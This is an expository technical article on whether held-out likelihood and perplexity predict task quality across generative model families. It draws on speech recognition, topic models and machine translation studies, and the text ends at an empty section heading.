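# Held-out likelihood as a predictor of task quality across families of generative models

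## Likelihood, task scores and model families

A generative model is a probability distribution, learned from examples, that can produce new examples such as sentences, images or translations. Researchers can evaluate it by its held-out likelihood, which is the probability it assigns to data it wasn't trained on, or by the quality of its outputs, for instance by comparing its translations with a professional's. Held-out likelihood takes little computation and doesn't require anyone to decide what a good output looks like, so researchers often use it to choose between models and hope that the model with the higher likelihood also produces better outputs.

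A model with higher held-out likelihood sometimes performs worse at its task. In *On the Discrepancy between Density Estimation and Sequence Generation*, Lee, Tran and colleagues (2020) trained systems to translate English into German and tested them on WMT'14, a standard set of sentences. Flow-base gave the reference translations an average log-likelihood of −1.23, and Transformer-big gave them −1.35. Higher is better, so Flow-base was the better model of how people translate these sentences. But its own translations were much worse. They scored 18.57 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations that runs from 0 to 100, compared with 29.39 for Transformer-big.

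In other comparisons, held-out likelihood and task scores rank models in almost the same order. Finding out when they do requires knowing exactly what each one measures, because some apparent disagreements come from how the scores are calculated, not from the models.

### Log-likelihood, cross-entropy and perplexity

Let P be the distribution that real data come from and Q the model. The log-likelihood of an item x is log Q(x). An autoregressive model generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), each conditioned on those before it, so its log-likelihood is a sum with one term per token:

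log Q(x) = log Q(x₁) + log Q(x₂ | x₁) + … + log Q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term in the likelihood depends on the true earlier tokens, not the ones the model would have chosen. In translation, each term also depends on the source sentence.

The average of −log Q(x) over a test set estimates the cross-entropy of the model on the data:

H(P, Q) = −E[log Q(x)], with x drawn from P

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with base 2 the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For any single x, −log Q(x) equals −log P(x) + log(P(x)/Q(x)). Averaging both sides over P gives

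H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the data, which is how unpredictable they are even to someone who knows P. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interpret cross-entropy as the average number of bits an ideal compressor needs when it uses the model's probabilities, and entropy as the lowest average possible for any lossless compressor.

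H(P) is the same for every model tested on the same data, so ranking models by held-out likelihood is the same as ranking them by KL divergence. Nobody knows H(P) for English, so a single score doesn't show how far a model is from perfect, but the difference between two scores is meaningful. The KL term is an average over real data, so likelihood measures how well a model covers what people wrote, while a task score measures the quality of what the model writes. The two must agree at zero divergence, because the model's samples are then indistinguishable from data. No actual model reaches zero divergence, and the formula doesn't determine which of two imperfect models will have the higher task score.

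Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) log Q(x))

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity ranks models exactly as per-token log-likelihood does and has the same main weakness.

### Comparing models that cut text differently

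The weakness is the word "per token". Each model comes with a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and different developers use different ones. A tokenizer with longer tokens leaves the model with fewer guesses to make, each of them harder. Token-level perplexity is for that reason biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences, as *Objective vs. Search* (2026) points out. The usual remedy is to divide the total by the number of bytes, which depends on the text alone. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion as

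bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (nats per token ÷ ln 2)

Suppose that model A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and a tokenizer that averages 4.0 bytes per token, while model B has a loss of 2.2 nats per token and averages 4.6 bytes per token. A has the lower perplexity, 7.4 against 9.0, but B has the lower loss per byte: 2.2 ÷ (4.6 × 0.693) = 0.69 bits, against 2.0 ÷ (4.0 × 0.693) = 0.72 bits for A. On a 1,000-byte passage, A's total loss is 500 nats over 250 tokens, and B's is about 478 nats over about 217 tokens. B therefore gives the passage a probability more than two billion times as high. Its perplexity is higher only because its total loss is divided by fewer tokens.

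Bits per character works the same way but counts characters instead of bytes. With either measure, models should be compared on the same text and preferably with the same amount of context. Huang and colleagues limited every model to a window of 1,900 tokens, because text is easier to predict when more of the preceding text is available. Neither measure is comparable across languages. A Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter takes one, so if two texts have the same number of characters and the same total log-likelihood, the Khmer text has fewer bits per byte. This is one reason *Apples to Apples?* (2026) uses bits per byte only for comparisons within one language.

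Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it "tokenizer-agnostic". *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this using models that had learned nothing and gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. If the measure ignored the tokenizer, these models would tie, but on English web text the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. A common kind of tokenizer builds its vocabulary by turning frequent strings in text into single tokens, so even such a model favours ordinary-looking text when it uses this tokenizer. This matters to someone who wants to credit the neural network alone. It doesn't harm ranking by likelihood, because the tokenizer's contribution is real probability on real text, and bits per byte correctly measures which pair of tokenizer and model gives the text more of it.

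### Exact likelihoods, bounds and estimates

So far the probability Q(x) has been something that one can simply compute. For an autoregressive model that is true. A latent variable model first draws hidden variables z and then generates x from them, so Q(x) is a sum or integral over every value that z might have taken, and for neural networks that integral is usually out of reach. The standard way around it is to train a second network that looks at x and guesses which z lay behind it. Call the distribution of its guesses R(z | x). Then

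ELBO(x) = E[log Q(x, z) − log R(z | x)], with z drawn from R

log Q(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(R(z | x) ‖ Q(z | x))

ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. The KL term in the second line is the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO. It measures how far the guessing network's distribution over z is from the model's true distribution. It is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood.

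The ELBO is a valid lower bound on a single model's log-likelihood, but it is less reliable for comparing two models. The difference between their ELBOs is the difference between their log-likelihoods minus the difference between their slacks (the gap between each model's log-likelihood and its ELBO). If the model with the higher log-likelihood has a much worse inference network, it can have the lower ELBO.

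*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) reports a case in which the ELBO and a much tighter estimate of the log-likelihood rank two models in opposite orders. Both were latent variable models trained on simplified photographs from CIFAR-10, one with a plain approximate posterior and one with a more flexible one. The flexible model had the higher ELBO (−864.28 nats to −869.12), but the plain model scored higher on the tighter estimate (−816.9 to −820.56). The ELBO was below the tighter estimate by 52.2 nats for the plain model and 43.7 for the flexible one, in both cases more than ten times the 3.7-nat gap between the models on the tighter estimate. The comparison used only 100 images, all from the training set, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how often. The same comparison on two collections of simpler images produced no reversal.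 Estimation error is an unlikely explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, because when the team checked their estimator on simulated data, upper and lower bounds on the true value were within one nat of each other.

Importance sampling gives the tighter estimates. The tester draws k values of z from R, computes the weight Q(x, z) ÷ R(z | x) for each, and takes the logarithm of the average weight. With k = 1 the expected result is the ELBO. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov proved in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) that a larger k never loosens the bound, and that the bound approaches the true log-likelihood as k grows, provided that the weights are bounded. The estimate's expected value never exceeds the true log-likelihood, and the chance that a single estimate overshoots by more than b nats is below e⁻ᵇ. Wu, Burda and colleagues rely on this limit on overshooting in *On the Quantitative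 Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016). They also found cases in which importance-weighted bounds, though reasonably accurate, led to wrong conclusions about models.

Lee and colleagues computed the likelihood of one translator, Transformer-big, exactly, and estimated that of the other, a latent variable model called Flow-base, from 1,000 samples. Any slack in the estimate lowers Flow-base's measured likelihood, so slack cannot explain its lead. The estimate did favour Flow-base by taking the true length of each reference translation as given, whereas an autoregressive model must also assign probability to where the translation ends. Diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly denoising a corrupted sequence, also often have only a bound on their likelihood. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models*, warn against reading that bound as if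 it were an exact autoregressive score.

### BLEU and decoding

Task scores have complications of their own. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, starts by counting how many of the single words in a system's output also occur in the reference translation. It does the same for runs of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference:

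BLEU = 100 × min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four shares over the whole test set, c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. The measure scores matching wording, not meaning. "The shop closes at noon" and "The store shuts at midday" share two words but no pair of adjacent words, so a good translation can score close to zero.

BLEU also depends on settings that papers often leave out. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored one system's German-to-English output under several common ways of splitting the reference into words, and the scores ranged from 31.2 to 33.0. On an English-to-Finnish test, adding a second reference translation raised the same system's score from 22.04 to 25.25. Small differences between papers therefore mean little, but the gap of almost 11 points between Transformer-big and Flow-base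 was measured by one team using one procedure, and is several times larger than the differences caused by word-splitting. *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026) reports that newer neural measures trained on human ratings track human judgement better than BLEU does, but BLEU is still widely used, according to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026).

Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into an output, such as the translation that BLEU scores. The obvious aim is to find the most probable sentence, but the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so in practice the search is approximate. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, and it can miss the most probable output. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 or "B" with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "A" and 0.9 after "B". Greedy decoding picks "A" and ends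 with an output of probability 0.30, although the best output starting with "B" has probability 0.36. Beam search keeps several partial outputs at each step, and a beam of width two would have found the better output here. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

Changing a model's decoder can change its BLEU score considerably but does not affect its held-out likelihood. A task score therefore depends on the decoder and the metric as well as the model, while held-out likelihood involves only the model.

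### What counts as a family

Lee and colleagues found that held-out likelihood and task scores agreed within model families but not between them. Other researchers have also compared models across families, but the word "family" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a result about one kind of family is weak evidence about the others.

A "model family" can mean a group of models that define probability in the same way. Autoregressive models multiply conditional probabilities, latent variable models integrate over hidden variables, and diffusion language models define probability through a denoising process. Lee and colleagues use the term in this sense, but they also count two latent variable models as different families if their hidden variables come from different kinds of distribution. "Model family" is best kept for this meaning.

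An *architecture* is the type of neural network inside the model. The Transformer is the most common, and state-space models are an alternative. Architecture and family can vary independently. Flow-base and Transformer-big both consist largely of Transformer layers, but they belong to different families because they define the probability of a sentence differently.

"Family" can mean *a developer's series*, such as Llama from Meta or Qwen from Alibaba. Models in one series tend to share much of their training data and often a tokenizer, and both can change from one series to the next. Huang and colleagues compared 31 public language models from many series, including one, Jamba, that mixes Transformer and state-space layers. All 31 are autoregressive, so the study can show whether likelihood predicts task scores across developers, but it does not test this across families in the probabilistic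 sense.

### Agreement inside groups and across them

There are two common ways to put a number on how well the scores agree. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1. When lower likelihood scores are better, as with perplexity or bits per byte, a good predictor has a correlation near −1. Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is the share of model pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If task scores rise with likelihood along a curve, tau is 1 and Pearson's r is somewhat below 1. The order is usually what matters when choosing between models.

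Either number depends on which models go into it. Here are six invented models from two groups:

| Model | Group | Held-out log-likelihood | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | −1.60 | 24 |
| A2 | A | −1.50 | 26 |
| A3 | A | −1.40 | 28 |
| B1 | B | −1.30 | 14 |
| B2 | B | −1.20 | 16 |
| B3 | B | −1.10 | 18 |

Pearson's r and tau are both exactly 1 within group A and within group B. Across all six models, Pearson's r is −0.69. Likelihood and task score put the 6 within-group pairs in the same order and the 9 cross-group pairs in opposite orders, so tau is (6 − 9) ÷ 15 = −0.2. Someone who chose the model with the highest likelihood would pick B3, which has a task score of 18, over A3, which has 28.

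In both groups, an extra 0.1 of log-likelihood goes with two more points on the task. The groups differ only by an offset, since at equal likelihood a model of type A would score 16 points above one of type B. If every B score were 16 points higher, ranking the six models by likelihood would give the same order as ranking them by task score. So when likelihood fails to predict scores across groups, it helps to check whether it also fails within each group or whether the groups merely have different offsets. If only the offsets differ, likelihood is still useful for tuning a model within its group.

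Groups this small call for some caution, because two unrelated scores will rank three models in the same order one time in six by chance. A perfect correlation within a group of three is meaningful only if it recurs on other datasets.

Pooling can also create a correlation that doesn't hold within the groups being pooled. In 2024 Tao and colleagues supported a new loss for comparing vocabularies by citing its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo grouped the same 56 data points by model size and found that the correlation within a size ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. When they subtracted each size's average from both measures, the correlation across all the points fell to 0.057. Both measures derive from likelihood, but the same problem can arise with task scores. Bigger models tend to do better on almost everything, so a set of models that spans a wide range of sizes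 will show a strong correlation between nearly any two measures of quality.

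## Speech recognition and topic models: the first tests of perplexity

Speech recognition was the first field to rely on perplexity in place of a task score. A classical recogniser combines two models. The acoustic model estimates how probable the recorded sound A would be if the speaker had said the words W, and the language model Q estimates how probable the words are to begin with. The recogniser searches for the transcript with the highest value of

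log P(A | W) + λ log Q(W)

where λ is a weight that engineers tune on separate recordings. The usual task score is the word error rate, which is the number of words that the recogniser got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure how difficult a recognition task was. It became the standard score for language models because it required only text, whereas measuring the word error rate required a working recogniser, transcribed recordings of the right kind of speech, and a new search through all the recordings for every language model.

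There was good reason to think perplexity and word error rate were related. The post *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports an experiment in which Lee and Chen changed only the language model in a recogniser of Wall Street Journal sentences. When the model predicted each word from the one before it, perplexity was 110 and the word error rate was 7.4%. Using the two previous words instead lowered perplexity to 58 and the error rate to 5.1%.

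### A power law with exceptions

Klakow and Peters (2002), in *Testing the correlation of word error rate and perplexity*, studied the relation systematically and found that it is close to a straight line when both scores are on logarithmic scales:

log(word error rate) = α log(perplexity) + β

The slope α gives the effect of a relative change in perplexity, and β depends on the recogniser and the recordings. Lee and Chen's two results imply an α of about 0.58, so a 10% cut in perplexity would remove about 6% of the errors. Later fits on two other recognition tasks gave an α of about 0.4, so the same cut would remove about 4%.

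Other researchers found that how well perplexity predicted the error rate depended on which models they compared. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld built more than thirty language models for a 1998 study. Perplexity predicted the error rate very well among n-gram models (which predict each word from the previous few, using counts) as long as the training text came from the same domain as the test. It did much worse when they included other kinds of model. Iyer and colleagues had found in 1997 that perplexity was also a poor predictor of whether recognition improved when they added newspaper and broadcast text to the training data for a model of telephone conversations.

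In 1999, Clarkson and Robinson wrote in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures* that much recent research had found the correlation between perplexity and error rate weaker than people once thought. Their own 50 models included cache models, which raise the probability of recently used words, and mixtures of several models. Perplexity was also an unreliable predictor of error rate for models that sorted words into categories, because it kept falling as researchers added categories even after the error rate had stopped improving.

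All these models are autoregressive, so they belong to one family in the probabilistic sense, but differences in training text or in how they use context were enough to weaken the correlation.

Researchers also disagreed about how much perplexity had to improve before it mattered. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* argues that the error rate should be linear in entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. Suppose a model becomes good enough to predict x% of the text perfectly. Its entropy falls by about x%, and the recogniser gets that portion right, so errors also fall by about x%. Because relative changes in entropy are much smaller than those in perplexity, a useful gain would require a large cut in perplexity. The paper calls these arguments weak and notes that many researchers had found no such correlation. Lee and Chen's results don't fit the simplest version of this argument either,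 because errors fell by 31% while entropy fell by 13% and perplexity by 47%.

### Why only the rivals matter

Perplexity depends on the probability of the correct words and nothing else. A recogniser has to choose between the correct words and others that sound like them. Suppose someone says "she peeled the pear", and the acoustic model cannot separate "pear" from "pair". Two language models give these probabilities for the last word:

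| Model | "pear" | "pair" | Recogniser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.020 | pair |
| B | 0.004 | 0.0001 | pear |

Model A gives the correct word 2.5 times as much probability as B does, so it has the better likelihood here, but it causes an error and B doesn't. B puts most of its probability on other words, perhaps "apple" or "potato". This lowers B's likelihood but doesn't harm the transcript, because those words don't match the recording.

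Chelba (2026), in *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition*, a note whose newest reference dates from 2002, gives this as the main reason for the poor correlation. Developers train language models to give high probability to correct sentences, and never train them to tell correct sentences from the mistakes that a particular acoustic model is likely to make. Chelba proposes measuring how probable each correct word is given the recording as well as the earlier words:

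exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wₖ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₖ, A))

The probabilities come from the recogniser's lattice, a graph of its most likely transcripts, so words that sound nothing like the recording have little effect on the measure. But computing them requires a recogniser and transcribed speech, which researchers used perplexity to avoid. Chelba reports no experiments with the measure.

*A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation* (Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf, 1999) proposed a less demanding correction that needs no audio. The measure compares the language model's score for each correct word with its score for the word it rated highest in that position. In two experiments it had correlations of 0.82 and 0.81 with word accuracy, while the correlations for perplexity were only 0.36 and 0.59 in magnitude. The highest-rated word may not sound like the correct one, but it is a specific competing word,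 and perplexity does not take specific competitors into account.

Even if acoustic rivals are what matter, perplexity probably worked because probabilities sum to one. A model that learns more about grammar or subject matter usually moves probability from wrong words to the correct one, and some of those wrong words are acoustic rivals. Among models built in the same way, a similar share of each improvement probably comes from rivals, so the error rate follows perplexity. A cache or a different source of training text can change that share.

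*Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning* (2025) assumes a perfect acoustic model and derives an upper limit on the word error rate that rises linearly with the logarithm of perplexity. A model with high perplexity can still make few errors under this limit, so the limit cannot establish which of two models will do better.

Recognition errors also depend on the search. *Lattice Rescoring Strategies for Long Short Term Memory Language Models* (2017) describes a neural language model with a perplexity of 80, against 178 for a count model with 1.1 billion n-grams. Rescoring lattices with the neural model requires approximations. Keeping more hypotheses at each point of lattices built with a two-word model reduced errors by a relative 2%, without changing the language model or its perplexity.

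### Neural language models in recognisers

Neural networks lowered perplexity much further than earlier methods had. *Recurrent neural network based language model*, a 2010 paper, reports that a mixture of recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read, reduced perplexity by around 50%. The error rate fell by around 18% on Wall Street Journal speech, but only by around 5% on a much harder task, where the older model was trained on far more text.

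This also made it possible to test whether the old relation held across architectures. Sundermeyer, Ney and Schluter (2015), in *From Feedforward to Recurrent LSTM Neural Networks for Language Modeling*, compared count models with three types of neural network on two large recognition tasks and found a strong correlation between perplexity and word error rate regardless of model type.

Many current recognisers are single neural networks trained to turn sound directly into text, and they learn something about language from their transcripts. Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, added external language models to such systems and measured the slope α again. On the harder recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, α was 0.267 for language models with perplexities below 50 and 0.092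 for those above. Halving perplexity therefore removes about 17% of errors in the lower range and about 6% in the upper. On spontaneous Spanish speech, α was 0.046 even in the lower range, so halving perplexity removes only about 3% of errors.

Zeineldeen and colleagues suggest that the difference between the tasks comes from how much the external model can add. For LibriSpeech, its training text was about 80 times as large as the recogniser's transcripts, and for Spanish about 6 times. Another of their experiments is consistent with this explanation. When they limited a recogniser to 0.3 seconds of sound at a time, adding a language model cut its error rate from 40.83% to 18.05%, a reduction of 56%. With the full recording available, the reduction was 22%, from 5.00% to 3.88%.

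They found a more direct sign of overlap in a recogniser with an autoregressive decoder, which in effect contains its own language model. They estimated this internal model's perplexity at 110. Among external models with perplexities above about 100, perplexity had almost no relation to the error rate, presumably because the internal model already provided the information they could add. Below 100 the slope was 0.20, and it rose to 0.29 when the team subtracted the internal model's score during the search.

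The same study also changed one language model's perplexity with little effect on the error rate, by dividing the model's raw scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Across seven temperatures, perplexity ranged from 34.1 to 135.1, but the error rate stayed between 3.71% and 3.87%. On the line fitted to ordinary models, a perplexity of 135 corresponds to an error rate of about 4.8%. Temperature doesn't change the order of the next-word candidates, and the study retuned λ each time, which largely cancels the rescaling. Perplexity penalises a model for being too confident or not confident enough, and in a recogniser λ can correct much of that.

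Large language models fit the trend less well. The team tested two sizes of Qwen2 and a Transformer trained on LibriSpeech text, and calculated perplexity per word because the models' tokenizers differed.

| Language model | Perplexity per word | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.02% |
| LibriSpeech Transformer | 54.5 | 3.75% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 355.5 | 4.42% |
| Same, with a line break as the end-of-sentence mark | 167.4 | 4.42% |
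| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 250.6 | 4.29% |
| Same, with a line break as the end-of-sentence mark | 122.4 | 4.29% |

The Transformer has the best perplexity, but changing the end-of-sentence symbol cut Qwen2's perplexity by more than half without affecting recognition. After further training on LibriSpeech, the Qwen2 models reached perplexities comparable to the Transformer's but still made more errors. That disadvantage disappeared when the team also switched them to the recogniser's vocabulary, which brought the error rate to 3.76% for the smaller model and 3.65% for the larger. Much of the mismatch between perplexity and recognition therefore came from tokenization and from how the team connected the models to the recogniser.

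### Topic models and the intrusion tests

A topic model represents each document in a collection as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over words. One topic might give high probability to "film", "theater" and "director". People read the topics to find out what a collection contains, but researchers usually compared topic models by held-out likelihood. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the models with higher likelihood also had topics that made more sense to people.

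They compared latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) with an older method, probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), and a newer one, the correlated topic model (CTM). The three differ mainly in their assumptions about topic proportions. pLSI fits the proportions separately for each document, LDA draws them from a distribution in which topics are nearly independent, and CTM allows some topics to occur together more often than others. The team trained each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 New York Times articles and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and kept a fifth of the documents for testing. These are the average log-likelihoods per word:

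| Collection and number of topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 50 | −7.3214 | −7.3335 | −7.3384 |
| New York Times, 100 | −7.2761 | −7.2647 | −7.2834 |
| New York Times, 150 | −7.2477 | −7.2467 | −7.2382 |
| Wikipedia, 50 | −7.5257 | −7.5332 | −7.5378 |
| Wikipedia, 100 | −7.4629 | −7.4385 | −7.4748 |
| Wikipedia, 150 | −7.4266 | −7.3872 | −7.4355 |

Chang and colleagues describe CTM as generally the best predictor, but on likelihood alone it leads in three of the six rows, and the gaps are small. Its largest lead over LDA, on Wikipedia with 150 topics, is about 4% in perplexity. The likelihoods are also approximate, because the team used a single estimate of each test document's topic proportions instead of averaging over all possible proportions. Adding topics had a more consistent effect, raising likelihood for every model on both collections.

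In the human tests, eight paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered each question. In *word intrusion*, a worker sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in one topic, and the sixth is an intruder that has low probability in that topic but high probability in another. If the topic is coherent, the intruder should be easy to spot. The score, called model precision, is the share of workers who pick the intruder, and guessing would give about 0.17. The top five words of one high-scoring LDA topic were "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". Another topic had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had placed it in the topic.

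*Topic intrusion* tests whether the model assigns sensible topics to documents. A worker reads a document's title and opening sentences and sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the document's main topics according to the model, and one is a low-probability topic chosen at random. The score is the average of

log(model's probability for the true intruder) − log(model's probability for the topic the worker chose)

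The topic log odds is zero if everyone finds the intruding topic, and it becomes more negative when workers reject topics that the model considered important. Under LDA, the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well, while "Book" scored badly because it covers history, science and commerce.

CTM did worst on both tests. LDA had the highest model precision in most cases, and LDA and pLSI generally beat CTM on topic intrusion. Average model precision ranged from roughly 0.65 to 0.80 and tended to fall as likelihood rose, including among versions of the same model with different numbers of topics. Topic intrusion scores fell as likelihood rose only for CTM, while those for LDA and pLSI stayed about the same regardless of the number of topics.

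The test itself may partly explain CTM's result. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that, because CTM's topics are correlated, the intruder could come from a topic closely related to the one on display, which would make it harder to spot. This objection applies less to the decline with more topics, which also appeared in the other models. But each trend within one model and collection rests on only three data points. The study is good evidence that higher likelihood doesn't guarantee clearer topics, but weaker evidence that it generally makes them worse.

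There is a simple reason why likelihood can miss the difference. A topic model calculates the probability of a word w in a document d by summing over topics z:

Q(w | d) = Σ Q(w | z) Q(z | d)

A topic model's likelihood depends only on each word's probability summed over topics, and quite different sets of topics can give nearly the same sums. Splitting a clear theme into several narrow, overlapping topics may improve the predictions slightly while making each topic harder to interpret. In speech recognition, the language model's probabilities directly affect which transcript the recogniser chooses, whereas someone browsing an archive with a topic model sees only the topics' word lists, not the word probabilities that likelihood measures.

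## Machine translation: autoregressive and latent variable models compared

The speech recognition experiments used only autoregressive language models, so they could not show whether held-out likelihood predicts task quality across models that define probability in different ways. Lee and colleagues tested this in machine translation, using models from three families trained on the same sentence pairs.

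The study covers five translation tasks. Two are English to German and German to English on WMT'14 data, with 4.5 million training pairs. Two more are English to Romanian and Romanian to English on WMT'16 data, with 612,000 pairs. The fifth is German to English on TED talks from IWSLT'16, with 197,000 pairs.

### How each family defines and produces a translation

The autoregressive models are Transformers in three sizes, with 17, 60 and 208 million parameters. They translate with beam search, keeping four partial translations at each step. The model takes the earlier tokens into account when choosing each new one, but it has to run once per token, which is slow.

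Non-autoregressive models save time by generating all the tokens at once. The simplest version treats the tokens as independent given the source, and it works badly. Suppose translators render "Happy birthday" as "Alles Gute" half the time and "Herzlichen Glückwunsch" the other half. A model with independent tokens gives "Alles" and "Herzlichen" a probability of 0.5 each in first position, and "Gute" and "Glückwunsch" 0.5 each in second position. Each correct phrase then has a probability of only 0.25, and the remaining 0.5 goes to the nonsensical mixtures "Alles Glückwunsch" and "Herzlichen Gute".

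Hidden variables can fix this. The model first draws z, which might settle which phrase to use, and then picks every token independently given z. The probability of a translation y of a source sentence x is then

Q(y | x) = ∫ Q(z | x) Πₜ Q(yₜ | z, x) dz

If half of the probability over z leads to each phrase, each phrase gets a probability of 0.5 and mixtures of the two get zero. In Lee and colleagues' models, z is a series of vectors, one for each position in the translation.

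The two latent variable families differ in Q(z | x), called the prior. Shu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Latent-Variable Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation with Deterministic Inference Using a Delta Posterior*, used a Gaussian prior. The source sentence determines a mean μₜ and a spread σₜ for each vector, and the vectors are independent of each other:

log Q(z | x) = Σ log N(zₜ; μₜ, σₜ)

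Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *FlowSeq*, used a normalizing flow, which passes Gaussian noise through a chain of invertible transformations. The result can follow a much more complicated distribution than the noise did, and its density is still easy to compute. If f is the function that turns z back into noise, then

log Q(z | x) = log N(f(z)) + log |det ∂f/∂z|

The last term corrects for stretching by f. If z has one dimension and f doubles all distances, the values of z lie twice as close together as the noise values, so their density is twice as high and the term adds log 2. Most of the transformation happens in layers that leave part of z unchanged and use that part and the source to compute how to scale and shift the rest. These layers are easy to invert. Lee and colleagues' Flow-small has 32 flow layers and Flow-base has 52.

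Finding the most probable translation exactly would require integrating over z for every candidate, so the latent variable models use an approximation from Shu and colleagues. A small network predicts the length of the translation. The procedure then sets z to a single value, the mean if the prior is Gaussian, and takes the most probable token at every position. The inference network takes this draft and the source as input and computes a better z, and the decoder picks all the tokens again. Lee and colleagues used one round of revision for their main results.

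The likelihood of a translation sums contributions from every value of z, but this procedure uses one value at a time. In the birthday example, a z between the two halves could produce a mixture even if the model's likelihood is as high as possible.

### English to German

These are the results for the seven models that Lee and colleagues trained on the original WMT'14 English-to-German data, in order of likelihood:

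| Model | Held-out log-likelihood | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-base | −1.23 | 18.57 |
| Transformer-big | −1.35 | 29.39 |
| Flow-small | −1.41 | 18.17 |
| Transformer-base | −1.44 | 28.18 |
| Gauss-large | −1.47 | 17.33 |
| Gauss-base | −1.51 | 15.74 |
| Transformer-small | −1.77 | 24.54 |

The seven models form 21 pairs. Likelihood and BLEU rank the two models in the same order in all five within-family pairs (three Transformer, one Gaussian and one flow) and in 9 of the 16 cross-family pairs. Kendall's tau is therefore (14 − 7) ÷ 21 = 0.33.

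That figure combines three types of pair with quite different rates of agreement. Likelihood and BLEU agree on which model is better in all four pairs of a flow model and a Gaussian model, because the flow models are better on both scores. They agree on four of the six pairs of a Transformer and a Gaussian model, but on only one of the six pairs of a Transformer and a flow model.

Transformer-small has the lowest likelihood and the fewest parameters of the seven models, yet it beats every latent variable model by about 6 BLEU points or more. Transformer-base and Flow-small have nearly equal likelihood, but Transformer-base scores 10 BLEU points higher. The BLEU gain that accompanies higher likelihood also differs between families. Transformer-big exceeds Transformer-small by 0.42 in log-likelihood and 4.85 BLEU points, while Flow-base exceeds Flow-small by 0.18 in log-likelihood and only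 0.40 BLEU points.

### The other four directions

The same count for every direction, again using only models trained on the original data, gives:

| Direction | Within-family pairs that agree | Cross-family pairs that agree | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 5 of 5 | 9 of 16 | 0.33 |
| German to English | 4 of 5 | 5 of 16 | −0.14 |
| English to Romanian | 2 of 3 | 4 of 12 | −0.20 |
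| Romanian to English | 3 of 3 | 5 of 12 | 0.07 |
| German to English, TED talks | 1 of 1 | 2 of 5 | 0.00 |

Lee and colleagues describe the cross-family result as an absence of correlation, which is right for the pooled figures but understates how regular the pattern is between Transformers and flow models. In 21 of the 22 pairs these two families form across the five translation directions, the model with the higher likelihood has the lower BLEU score. Flow-base has the highest likelihood in every direction, so choosing by likelihood would always select it, although it scores 5 to 11 BLEU points lower than the best Transformer.

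The evidence about the two kinds of prior is much less clear. According to the paper's abstract, a flexible prior gives worse translations than a simple one. On the original data, though, Flow-base beats Gauss-base on BLEU in four of the five directions, by 0.5 to 2.8 points, and loses only on English to Romanian. Compared with Gauss-large, the flow models score clearly higher on English to German, slightly higher on German to English, and lower in both Romanian directions. The abstract's claim better describes the models trained by distillation, that is, on a Transformer's translations instead of human ones.

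The flow model may have lost on Romanian because of its implementation. Flow-base is a reimplementation of a model by Ma and colleagues, and it scores about the same as theirs on the German WMT'14 tasks. On Romanian it scores 27.49 and 27.14, where they reported 29.26 and 30.16. The two teams did not prepare the data identically, so the comparison is rough, but with the original scores the flow model would beat both Gaussian models in both directions.

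### Agreement within a family

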